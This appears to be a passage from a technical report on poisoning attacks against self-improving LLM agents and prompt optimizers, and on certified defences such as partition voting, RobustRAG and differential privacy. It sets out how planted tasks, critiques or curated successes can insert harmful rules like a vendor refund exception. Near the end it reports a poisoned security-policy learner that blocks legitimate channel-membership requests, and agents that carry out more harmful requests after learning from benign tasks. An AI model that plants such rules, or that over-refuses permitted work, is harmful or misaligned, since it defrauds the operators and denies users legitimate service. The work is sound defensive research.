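*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the documents with a robust average of their embeddings. The system retrieves eight documents, forms all 56 possible subsets of three, and joins the three embeddings in each subset into one vector. For each vector, it finds the angle within which about half of the other vectors lie, and it picks the subset with the smallest angle. This is similar to choosing a medoid, but among subsets instead of single documents. The system then averages the three embeddings in the chosen subset, giving more weight to documents that resemble the question.

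An open-weight model can take this average directly as input instead of text. Closed models such as GPT-3.5 accept only text, so for these models Tan and colleagues used Llama3-8B to compute the embeddings and decode the average into text. They do not describe the decoding step in detail. The attack success rate ranged from 0% to 9% across six models, three datasets and four attacks, and the models that relied on decoded text did about as well as the others.

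Using subsets lowers the number of poisoned documents the method can tolerate, because one poisoned document spoils every subset that contains it. The proof requires clean subsets to outnumber spoiled ones. With one poisoned document in eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The guarantee therefore covers one poisoned document in eight, while an ordinary median of eight values can tolerate three.

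The certificate limits how far the aggregate can turn but does not constrain the model's answer. Under attack, the average certified limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model, dataset and attack. Tan and colleagues say the method does not depend on any geometric separation between clean and poisoned texts, but in their appendix they assume such a separation to show that the chosen subset is clean. They acknowledge there that no geometric method can guarantee a clean subset without it.

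### How far the median can move

Both defences depend on honest documents agreeing, which is reasonable when they all answer one question. Critiques in a batch describe different failures. The bound behind RAGSentinel shows how much this matters. Let Δ be the largest distance between two honest vectors, k the number of vectors and k′ the number of poisoned ones. Suppose the geometric median lies at a distance t from the average of the honest vectors, with t larger than Δ. Every vector pulls the median towards itself with a strength of one. At least (t − Δ)/(t + Δ) of each honest vector's pull points back towards the honest average, and the poisoned vectors can resist with a total strength of at most k′. The pulls balance at the median, so

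(k − k′)(t − Δ)/(t + Δ) ≤ k′

and rearranging gives

t ≤ k/(k − 2k′) · Δ

With three poisoned vectors in ten, the median can therefore lie up to 2.5Δ from the honest average. If the embeddings have length one, this average and the median can never be more than 2 apart, so a bound of 2 or more excludes nothing. The last column in this table shows how similar every pair of honest critiques has to be before the bound excludes anything at all:

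| Poisoned critiques in ten | Bound | Cosine similarity needed between all honest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25Δ | above −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.67Δ | above 0.28 |
| 3 | 2.5Δ | above 0.68 |
| 4 | 5Δ | above 0.92 |

Real critiques can be much less similar than this. In an example from Han and colleagues, one critique is that the prompt requires "Yes" or "No" without explaining what the labels mean, and another is that it needs more varied examples. Both are valid, but their cosine similarity is only 0.13, so they are 1.32 apart. With three poisoned critiques in ten, the bound would be 3.3. Han and colleagues chose this example to illustrate disagreement, so typical pairs may be closer.

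Even a tighter bound does not guarantee that the geometric median points in a useful direction. The bound that Acharya and colleagues used for panels of judges puts the median within 1.11r of the honest average when three vectors in ten are bad, where r is the largest distance from that average to an honest vector. Suppose seven honest critiques all have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with each other. Their average then has length 0.50, and each lies 0.86 from it, so the median is within 0.96 of the average. A ball of that radius around the average contains the origin, so the bound allows the median to point in any direction.

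In the refund example, the six order-number critiques would probably agree closely, but a gift-order critique in the same batch would increase Δ for the whole honest group. If the other three critiques came from vendor tasks, the median would still sit near the order-number critiques, because those six are a majority of the batch. But the gift-order critique could easily be further from the median than the vendor critiques, which concern the same check as the order-number critiques. Trimming would then remove the gift-order critique first, even though its lesson is true.

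### Small edits that reverse an instruction

Even a tight bound would be useful only if a small distance meant a small difference in what the agent does. Numeric gradients have this property under standard assumptions, because an update close to the honest one changes the loss by a similar amount. Han and colleagues' proof that MAPGD converges makes a similar assumption for text by treating the loss as smooth in the embedding space. It also assumes that fused critiques point in a direction that improves the prompt.

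Embedding similarity can miss a reversal of meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a guard in a working agent system that was supposed to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The guard raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and one to administer it had a similarity of 0.9608. The guard did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

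Reversing a sentence's meaning can move its embedding less than restating it faithfully, because a reversal often changes one or two words while a restatement may replace nearly all of them. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on 20 starting sentences, and the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases. The gap came mostly from word overlap. When Frias matched the reversals and restatements for overlap, the reversals usually moved the embedding more, and the two best set-ups placed the reversal further away than the restatement in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The samples were small, with ten pairs per condition, and came from a single project.

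Other work also finds that negation changes a text's embedding. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a short phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length in a model that handles both images and text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts from the finding that a sentence and its negation have very similar embeddings. The two findings are compatible, because for vectors of length one, a similarity of 0.9608 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, close to the 0.31 for the short phrases. A distance of about 0.3 is small compared with the 1.32 between two valid critiques of different problems, though the comparison is rough because these figures come from different encoders.

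The same comparison weakens PRA-RAG's certificate as a guarantee for instructions. Reversing the drug instruction rotated its embedding by about 16 degrees, a third of the smallest average limit that Tan and colleagues certified, so a critique's meaning could be reversed while its embedding stays well within those limits.

Embedding similarity is also a poor way to detect conflicts between critiques. MAPGD treats two critiques as conflicting when their similarity is below 0.3, which catches critiques about different subjects. An instruction to check every order number and an instruction to skip the check for one vendor share a subject and most of their words, so MAPGD would probably group them together. The fusing model would then have to reconcile them, and that step has no guarantee.

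A better encoder may not be enough. When Frias put one of the strongest encoders into the guard, the guard scored 0.43 on separately written examples, where guessing scores 0.5. A rule that also used word overlap scored 0.75 on the examples used to build it but 0.53 on the new ones. A developer who wants to trim critiques by distance should therefore test the encoder on pairs from their own domain. These should include reversals and faithful rewrites with the same amount of word overlap, written by someone who didn't tune the filter.

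### A planted critique at the centre

An adversary can also aim for the middle of the honest critiques. Quan and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because a document that states a false answer leaves a trace in the encoder's internal state that careful wording cannot remove. They tested this with an adversary who knew every step of the filter. For each question, the adversary generated 50 poisoned documents and submitted the one that looked most likely to pass. On one dataset, this raised the attack success rate only from 8% to 11%.

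This is encouraging, but choosing the best of 50 existing documents is a much weaker attack than repeatedly revising one against the filter. Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if the adversary could query the encoder directly. The argument also depends on the honest documents contradicting the false one, but no honest critique in the refund example contradicts the vendor rule. A critique that repeats the order-number lesson and adds the exception would be mostly correct, and its embedding would probably be near the centre.

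The medoid is especially exposed to this because it passes one critique to the editor word for word. Suppose four honest critiques lie at the corners of a square, each at a distance of 1 from the center, and a planted critique lies at the center. The planted critique's distances to the others total 4, while each honest critique's total about 5.8, so the planted critique is the medoid. By the usual definition, the medoid has not broken down, since the chosen vector is the exact average of the honest ones. But by the breakdown number for a chosen rule, one poisoned task is enough to break it.

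Krum, which selects one worker's gradient, can also pick a bad worker's vector. In numeric training, this does little damage if the vector is close enough to the honest ones, because the server uses only its numbers. With text critiques, the editor reads the text behind the chosen vector, including an exception that barely affected the embedding.

Poisoning an optimizer is in one respect harder than poisoning a document database, because the critic writes the critique and the adversary therefore has less control over its embedding. However, this puts no limit on the attack.

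### Turning the result back into an instruction

Using the geometric median itself would avoid copying anyone's critique, but a model then has to decode it into text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) averaged the embeddings of mild and intense versions of the same sentences. SONAR, an encoder with a matching decoder, turned the averages into coherent sentences of intermediate intensity.

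Instructions such as "check the order number" and "skip the check" have no natural midpoint, unlike a mild and an intense sentence. A decoder could produce a softened rule, such as checking when convenient, that no critic suggested and that fits none of the tasks. The decoder is also a language model, so a certificate for the vector does not extend to the text. A developer could embed the decoded text and measure its distance from the median. This would catch text on the wrong subject, but the drug example shows that it could miss a reversal.

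PRA-RAG may succeed with decoded text partly because the text only has to help the model give a short factual answer, which can survive the loss of most other details. When Tan and colleagues gave the model the three selected documents instead of their average, the attack success rate was higher in all six comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points, but accuracy was better in three. Averaging may therefore help partly by blurring the details of any remaining poison. But an instruction for an agent often depends on its details, including conditions and exceptions.

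Trimming avoids decoding because the surviving critiques are already text. A language model still has to merge them, though, so trimming reduces the number of planted critiques that reach the merge but doesn't limit how much each one can influence the result.

### Medians within clusters

A natural way to handle disagreement is to cluster the critiques first and take a median or medoid within each cluster, which restores some agreement. Six order-number critiques are much less spread out on their own than in a batch with a gift critique, so the bound on the median is tighter. If a seventh critique in the cluster were planted, the median could move by at most 7/5 of that smaller spread.

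The drawback of clustering is that honest critiques have to be a majority in every cluster. The two vendor tasks are a small share of the refund shop's pool, but their critiques could make up an entire cluster. If they did, the median of that cluster would be a planted critique or a point between two of them, and the optimizer would treat it as the consensus. RobustRAG gets an answer from each document separately before combining the answers. It avoids this problem because a document's content doesn't affect how the system groups it.

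Small clusters that contain honest critiques are also fragile, because one or two planted critiques can break the median. MAPGD's K-means algorithm places each cluster's centre at the ordinary mean of its members, so planted critiques can also move the centre and change which honest critiques the algorithm assigns to the cluster.

A minimum cluster size would remove isolated planted critiques, but it would also remove isolated true ones. The refund shop has two gift tasks and two vendor tasks, so no minimum applied to the whole pool can keep the gift lesson and drop the vendor rule. With a minimum of three, an adversary can get the vendor rule accepted by adding just one more task, while the gift lesson is excluded until another customer asks about a gift.

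## Voting across separate task groups, and certified bounds

To avoid planted clusters, an optimizer can divide the tasks into groups before the critic writes anything, and keep the groups apart until they vote. With this *isolation*, a poisoned task can affect only its own group, so *k* poisoned tasks can change the votes of at most *k* groups, whatever text the tasks contain.

### What a certificate covers

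A *certificate* is a proved statement that up to a given number of poisoned tasks cannot change a given outcome. For example, a developer might certify that three poisoned tasks cannot change the refund agent's refusal of one request. The proof has to cover every set of three tasks, including tasks written by someone who knows how the defence works.

Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns against measuring a defence's robustness by attacking it, because a better attack may do more damage, as CPInj did to prompt merging. A certificate puts a lower limit on what a defence can withstand, whereas attacks give only an upper limit. The two limits can be far apart, so an outcome without a certificate may still be hard to change.

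### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the argument for image classifiers. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. All k classifiers vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

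Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. The proof holds however the classifiers learn, even if a single bad example gives the adversary complete control of its group's vote.

Each example's group has to depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to groups in rotation, inserting one at the front would move every later example to a different group and could change all the classifiers. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

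Suppose the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Changing one vote can narrow the gap by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. The result is therefore safe against

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap has to be reduced by one before halving.

Suppose 15 versions of the refund agent, each built from its own group of tasks, vote 11 to 4 to refuse a request. The gap is seven, so ρ is 3. Three poisoned tasks could narrow the vote to 8 to 7 at most, and reversing it would take a fourth. If the data already contains up to three poisoned tasks, removing them would not change the result either, so the shop can use the certificate without starting from a clean set of tasks.

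Replacing a task counts as two changes because it removes a task from one group and may add one to another, so the 11 to 4 vote is safe against only one replaced task. If an adversary can change only reference answers, and the hash uses the instruction but not the answer, an altered task stays in its group and the vote is safe against three altered answers.

The guarantee also covers triggers that have no effect on a classifier trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The 15 agents vote on a request that names the planted vendor as they do on any other input.

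The drawback is that each classifier learns from less data. These are some of Levine and Feizi's results:

| Data | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
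| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting corrects many separate errors, so digit classifiers that are each wrong half the time can together label 93% of images correctly. For photographs, which are harder to learn from, moving from 50 groups to 250 lowered the accuracy and weakened the certificate, because the votes were more divided.

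*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example in several groups. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partitioning and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the groups use the most data-efficient learner available. That condition favours language models, which can write a usable rule after seeing a single task. A single poisoned task can therefore plant a rule in its group, but the certificate already allows for that.

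### RobustRAG and votes on free text

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas two correct written answers may have few words in common. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, was the first certified defence for free-form text generation. It gives each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, to a separate model call. If one passage in ten is poisoned, the other nine answers are unaffected. The system then combines the answers in one of two ways.

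In the first method, a program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops keywords with low counts and sorts the rest alphabetically. A language model then writes the final answer from the question and these keywords, without the passages. With ten answers and the default settings, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, so one poisoned passage cannot introduce a new keyword by itself.

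The last step still uses a language model that reads a shared input, but the adversary can produce only a few different inputs. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Eight of the nine clean answers contain "Canberra" and one contains "Sydney". The poisoned answer cannot remove "Canberra" or introduce "Perth", but it can give "Sydney" its second vote. The final model therefore receives either "Canberra" alone or both names. To certify the question, a developer runs the model on both inputs and records the worse result. The procedure cannot certify a question if more than about 15 keywords could be either included or left out, because there would be too many combinations to try.

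The second method combines the answers as the model writes them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities across the separate calls, picks the token with the highest total, and has every call continue from it. One call can add at most 1 to any token's total, so if the clean calls put a token more than 1 ahead of all the others, a single poisoned passage cannot change the choice. For long texts, when the gap is small, RobustRAG can instead use a token predicted without any passages, which the adversary cannot influence.

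Xiang and colleagues tested keyword counting on 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that always picked its most probable token. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack, and they certified 38% against one poisoned passage in ten. The same model without the defence answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. Under two actual attacks, RobustRAG still answered 72% correctly, so about a third of the questions usually got correct answers that the proof did not cover.

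Certification worked much better on multiple-choice questions from the same source, where a plain majority vote answered 81% correctly and certified 71%. These questions are easier, and their fixed answers also avoid the problem of different wordings. In all these tests, the useful clean passages must outnumber the poisoned ones, and the certified share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as the undefended system.

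### Later certificates for generated text

A certificate against any change in the output can be stricter than a developer needs. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish *stability*, which means that the output cannot change, from *validity*, which means that the adversary cannot produce one particular harmful output. Suppose eight refund agents vote to refuse a request, seven vote to ask for more information and none vote to approve it. The decision is unstable because one poisoned task could change the result from refusing to asking. If the adversary wants approval and approval loses ties, it would need six poisoned tasks, enough to move three votes from each of the other options and leave them with five and four.

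Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an adversary would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the models call a particular wrong tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay, but a developer would still have to pay for 500 models.

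Some later methods use random samples instead of fixed groups. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies this to an agent that stores memories from its users. For each question, the system retrieves 20 memories, draws five random samples of five memories each, and answers the question from each sample. A judge model classifies each answer separately, and the system uses the majority classification. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, each sample contains it with probability 1/4, and the probability that at least three of the five samples contain it is 10.4%. This is the certified limit on the attack's success rate. Sharma measured a rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. By the same formula, a second poisoned memory would raise the limit to 40%.

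Sharma argues that fixed groups fail when a persistent adversary keeps adding poisoned entries until every group contains one. This is correct, and random samples also fail against enough poisoned entries. Both kinds of certificate assume a maximum number of poisoned entries, so an operator has to enforce that maximum, for example by limiting how many tasks each customer can contribute.

### A vote on proposed edits

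The partition argument can also be applied to critiques. The design below is a constructed example, not a published or tested system. Suppose the refund shop has 60 tasks, some of which may be poisoned, and wants to update its agent text:

1. A hash of each task assigns it to one of 15 groups, so a group has four tasks on average.
2. Every group starts with the same agent text. The agent attempts the group's tasks, and separate critic and editor calls turn the results into a list of proposed edits. No call sees anything from another group.
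3. A program counts how many groups propose each edit, with at most one vote per group for any edit.
4. The program adopts an edit if at least six groups propose it.

Let s be the number of groups that would propose an edit if the poisoned tasks were removed. Since k poisoned tasks can affect at most k groups, the number of votes v that the program counts must satisfy

s − k ≤ v ≤ s + k

With a threshold of six, the program is certain to reject the edit if s + k ≤ 5 and certain to adopt it if s − k ≥ 6. No clean group would propose the vendor rule, so s is 0 and the adversary needs six poisoned tasks in six different groups. If nine clean groups would propose a true lesson, the program still adopts it with three poisoned tasks, even if all three make their groups drop it.

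| Groups that would propose the edit without poison, s | Result without poison | Poisoned tasks that cannot change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejected | 5 |
| 3 | Rejected | 2 |
| 5 | Rejected | 0 |
| 6 | Adopted | 0 |
| 9 | Adopted | 3 |
| 15 | Adopted | 9 |

A poisoned group can vote for several edits, but these limits hold for all edits simultaneously. Although the shop sees only v, it can conclude that at least v − k clean groups (those without poisoned tasks) proposed the edit if at most k tasks are poisoned. If no more than five tasks are poisoned, every adopted edit therefore has the support of at least one clean group.

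Six tasks are 10% of the pool. The certificate would cover the two smallest budgets that Lin and colleagues tested for BadEvolve (one and five poisoned tasks), but not their main budget of 20, which could reach all 15 groups. A secret key in the hash would make the attack somewhat harder because the adversary could not choose each task's group, and six tasks placed at random fall into six different groups only 32% of the time.

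Small groups also miss lessons. The order-number problem affects 60% of the shop's tasks, so 97% of groups of four contain at least one example. A lesson has to apply to about a fifth of all tasks before nine groups can be expected to see it. The gift-order lesson would get too few votes. The next section addresses this problem.

Sharing trusted data can reduce this loss. In a variant for adversaries who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi let every classifier learn from all the images and divided only the labels among the groups. With 250 groups, accuracy on the photographs was 90.3%, compared with 55.7% for the basic method. The refund shop could similarly give every group the tasks that its own staff wrote and checked, and divide only outside tasks among the groups. Each poisoned task would still reach only one group, but the shop would have to run its own tasks 15 times.

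### Adopted edits can still be bad

The certificate limits how much poisoned tasks can change the vote, but it does not measure whether an edit improves the agent. If the critic makes the same mistake on many clean tasks, the resulting edit could win the vote, and the certificate would show only that poisoned tasks were not responsible.

Edits near the threshold are also easy to manipulate. If five clean groups propose a harmful edit, one poisoned task can get it adopted. One poisoned task can also block a good edit that exactly six groups propose. An adversary who knows roughly what the clean groups will propose could therefore do more damage by supporting a harmful edit some of them already propose than by planting a new one.

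The vote also covers each edit separately. Darshan and Divekar found that some instructions helped an LLM judge individually but made it worse when they shared a prompt. Voting across 15 groups cannot detect this because the combined text is never tested on any of them.

### Deciding when two edits are the same

The program must match equivalent edits before it can count votes. Requiring identical wording keeps the groups isolated, but honest groups will describe the same lesson in different ways. Ghitu and Wicker note that votes on long phrases spread across slightly different versions. Sharma describes a related *consistent minority effect*, in which a few identical poisoned answers beat a larger number of honest answers that vary in wording. A fixed threshold prevents this. Three identical planted edits would beat 12 differently worded honest ones if the most common edit won, but they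 would not reach six votes. However, the honest lesson might not reach six votes either.

A language model could recognise paraphrases, but giving it all the proposals at once would recreate the weakness of having one LLM merge them. Comparing two proposals at a time is safer because each planted text then affects only its own comparisons. But if the program joins every matching pair into a cluster, a planted edit that matches two different honest edits would join their clusters and combine their votes.

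An attacker can also exploit the choice of wording. Suppose nine groups propose checking the order number, and one poisoned group proposes checking it for everyone except the vendor. If the program counts all ten as the same edit and adopts the poisoned group's wording, a single poisoned task has added the exception with the support of nine honest votes.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise comparison in a defence with a proven guarantee. The system answers a question from each document separately. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. The guarantee allows up to a fifth of the documents to be poisoned, but it assumes limits on the small model's error rates, including on answers that an adversary influenced. With two of ten documents poisoned,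 for example, the model must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than 6.25% of honest pairs. The proof also requires a sufficiently large number of documents.

The model they used scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a test of deliberately difficult cases. These scores cover more than contradictions, so they do not directly show whether the model meets the conditions. The lower score is still a concern, because an adversary can search for text that the model gets wrong. An adversary could do the same to a model that matches edits.

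The safest option is a list of possible edits that the developer writes before seeing any tasks. Each group picks from the list, the program counts the choices, and the developer's wording goes into the agent text. This turns the vote into a multiple-choice question, the case in which RobustRAG had its best certificate. The vendor rule could never be adopted because it would not be on the list, but the list would also exclude any true lesson the developer had not anticipated. A more flexible version could have each group choose a condition and an action from two short lists, and count two edits as the same only if both match.

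RobustRAG's keyword counting works less well for instructions than for facts. The words "check", "skip" and "order number" could each pass the threshold with votes from a different set of edits, and a model would then have to infer how they fit together.

### When the same group can give different answers

Language model output is often partly random, so the same group may produce different edits on two runs. A developer who runs an open-weight model can fix the random seeds, as Levine and Feizi did. If a hosted model's output isn't repeatable, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

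Suppose each clean group has an independent 2% chance of proposing the vendor rule by accident, while every poisoned group always proposes it. The program adopts the rule if at least 6 − k of the 15 − k clean groups also propose it:

| Poisoned tasks, each in its own group | Chance that the program adopts the vendor rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 18% |

With repeatable output and no accidental proposals, all three figures would be zero. True lessons are also less certain to be accepted. If nine clean groups each propose a lesson 90% of the time and three of them are then poisoned, the other six must all propose it, which happens only 53% of the time. The developer would have to estimate the 2% and 90% from repeated runs on trusted tasks, so the bound would depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

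### Why a second round is harder to certify

After the vote, every group receives the same new agent text. If a poisoned task changed that text, the task now influences all 15 groups, so counting groups no longer limits its effect.

If the poisoned tasks could not have changed any decision in the first round, the new text is exactly what the clean tasks would have produced, and the same argument applies to the second round. A run of several rounds is therefore certified if every decision in every round is certified and the program always inserts adopted edits in the same way.

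This condition is hard to meet. If up to three tasks may be poisoned, the shop cannot certify the decision on any edit that receives between three and eight votes, and one such edit is enough to break the chain. An adversary who controls three tasks can create one by making three groups propose the same new edit. The program would reject it, but the shop could not rule out that, without the poisoned tasks, six groups would have proposed it.

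An optimizer that makes only one update, such as Trace2Skill, is easier to certify, but a vote would have to replace its merging step.

### Separate optimizers that vote on answers

A developer can also avoid sharing the text. The developer runs a separate, complete optimizer on each of the 15 groups' tasks for any number of rounds, which produces 15 agents. All 15 answer each request, and a program counts their answers. Levine and Feizi's proof then applies directly, because it makes no assumption about what happens inside a group. An optimizer can merge critiques with a language model or keep a memory of past rounds, as long as its output is repeatable and no data from other groups' tasks reaches it.

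*COPA* (2022) uses this approach in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy for choosing actions. It trains a separate policy on each part of the data, lets the policies vote on every action and computes a certificate for each step. A refund agent could use the same kind of vote before each tool call.

| | Vote on edits | Vote on answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | Whether an edit enters the agent text | The answer to one request |
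| Rounds of optimization covered | One, or more if every decision is certified | Any number |
| Agents to run for each request | 1 | 15 |
| What each agent has learned | Every edit that passed the vote | Only what its own four tasks taught it |
| What the program has to match | Proposed edits | Final answers or tool calls |

Voting on answers gives the stronger guarantee and is simpler to apply when the possible answers are "approve", "refuse" and "ask for more information". The shop also learns how secure each decision is, and could send close votes to a member of staff. But handling 10,000 requests would take 150,000 agent runs, while voting on edits adds no runs when the agent is used afterwards.

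Separate agents also cannot combine what they have learned. Suppose nine of the 15 groups learn one lesson and nine learn another, and only an agent that knows both can handle a certain request correctly. If the lessons are spread independently, about five agents will know both, and the other ten may outvote them. A vote on edits would have adopted both lessons and put them in the same agent text.

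### Bounds from differential privacy

The nearest published guarantees for a complete prompt optimizer come from research on privacy. A random procedure M has *differential privacy* if changing one record in its data can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. For any set of outcomes S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This report writes the privacy parameter as λ instead of the usual ε, because ε already stands for the contamination fraction. A poisoned task is also a record, so the same inequality limits its effect. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this bound to certify jointly trained models against a limited number of poisoned users or examples.

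*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write a private prompt one token at a time. Separate groups of examples vote on each token, and the program adds randomness to the vote. In the main experiments, λ was 8, a common setting in privacy research, which lets one example multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁸, or about 2,981. If a planted rule had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in the prompt without poison, one poisoned example could raise that to about 30% without violating the guarantee.

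*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) achieved a much tighter limit, with λ at most 0.71 for a whole three-round run. Changing one record can then roughly double the probability of an outcome. The factors multiply, so changing six records could multiply that probability by about 71, for example from 0.1% to about 7%.

DP-ES gets this limit by keeping the tasks, and any feedback based on them, away from the model that rewrites the prompts, so it doesn't learn from critiques. The model suggests variations, and a program adds random noise to their scores on the tasks, then uses the noisy scores to choose among them. On grade-school mathematics, DP-ES reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for TextGrad, which has no privacy guarantee, and 49.5% for Liu and colleagues' version of DP-OPT.

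Even the scores may have contributed little to that result. They range from 0 to 1, and at the published settings the noise has a standard deviation of 1, far larger than the likely difference between two reasonable prompts. Most of the accuracy probably came from what the model already knew about writing prompts, and an optimizer that barely uses its tasks is easy to protect from poisoned ones.

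## Telling a planted lesson from a rare true one

A vote among separate groups can keep the vendor rule out of the refund agent's text, but it also keeps out the gift-order lesson, because few groups propose either one. Trimming the most unusual critiques works only if planted lessons look unusual, and several attacks from 2026 use lessons that look normal.

### Lessons that are correct on their own task

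Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, attacked agents that summarise past conversations into general rules. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the agent's prompt or memory, but who submits unusual cases where a method gives the right result although it would fail on most ordinary tasks. Each case includes a plausible but exaggerated warning against using any other method. The harm comes when the agent turns these cases into a rule. In a medical example, the agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the worst possible outcome, and later diagnosed dengue fever in a patient who had chikungunya, a less dangerous disease with similar symptoms.

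The attack was limited to ten cases in each of three domains. With GPT-4o, its success rate was 59% on grade-school mathematics, 52% on medical questions and 72% on tool use, where the aim was to make the agent waste calls. In one set-up, accuracy on mathematics fell from 92.9% to 38.6%. An LLM auditor that looked for harmful, false or illogical content cut the success rates of four older attacks to below 15%, but OEP still succeeded 40% of the time.

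Without the warnings, correct cases did little damage, and the attack succeeded only 10% to 18% of the time. The attack was also weak when most of the cases the agent summarised together were honest, and strongest when all were poisoned. Ten poisoned cases in a large, mixed pool might therefore do much less harm.

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour using only real successes. They first tried two older attacks that put the planted behaviour openly into individual records. The skill-writing systems rejected 24 of 36 attack attempts and wrote the complete behaviour into a skill only three times. In the SkillPoison attack, the adversary instead chooses which verified successful attempts the system learns from and attaches notes on why they succeeded, but cannot change the attempts or their results. The system then turns a behaviour that really helped in each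 attempt into a general rule and leaves out the conditions that made it appropriate.

With 15 chosen attempts, the success rates were:

| Test | Trace2Skill | AutoSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 71% | 74% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 96% | 18% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 37% | 31% |

On the second test, the agent applied the target rule in 98.6% of cases with Trace2Skill's unpoisoned skill and 99.5% with the poisoned one, but accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. A filter that counted how often the agent applied the rule would have detected almost no difference between the two skills.

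However, the systems built each skill from 15 attempts, and the adversary could choose 15, so these results seem to describe an adversary who controls the whole training set. On the sentence-implication test with AutoSkill, accuracy was 24% under the full attack but 96% without the notes, so ignoring contributors' explanations may prevent much of the damage. The skill that scored 3.8% would fail even a crude accuracy check, since guessing on a yes-or-no test should score about 50%. When Zhang and colleagues adapted OEP to the same systems, it succeeded in at most 20.5% of cases, which suggests that its results for conversational memory do not carry over directly to skill optimizers.

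### A defence that learns too much from a real attack

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which writes security policies after an agent has done something harmful. The attacker hides an instruction in a message or web page to add an outsider to a private channel. If the agent follows it, SED correctly classifies the episode as harmful, but may then write a policy that treats all changes to channel membership as unsafe, including those the user asks for.

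Over ten runs, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks with a clean version of SED, but only 18 (36%) after an attack using one such episode. It still completed every unrelated task, and SED still blocked all 60 test injections, so a test of security alone would have missed the problem. In another ten poisoned runs, the success rate was 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in all 20 poisoned runs.

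The attack needs an agent that obeys the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not, which left SED with nothing to learn from.

The episode was a real attack, so SED should learn from it rather than discard it. SED's error was generalising too far. OEP and SkillPoison exploit the same step from particular cases to a general rule, so checking each case for errors is not enough.

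### When honest tasks cause the harm

Learning can weaken safety even when nobody has tampered with the tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models learn only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. The share that the agents carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 14 percentage points on one and by 2 to 12 on the others.

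On one benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before learning and 51% afterwards. The longer prompt did not cause the increase, since the figure was 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. They attribute the increase to the experience's content, which is mostly advice on how to complete tasks, with little about when to refuse.

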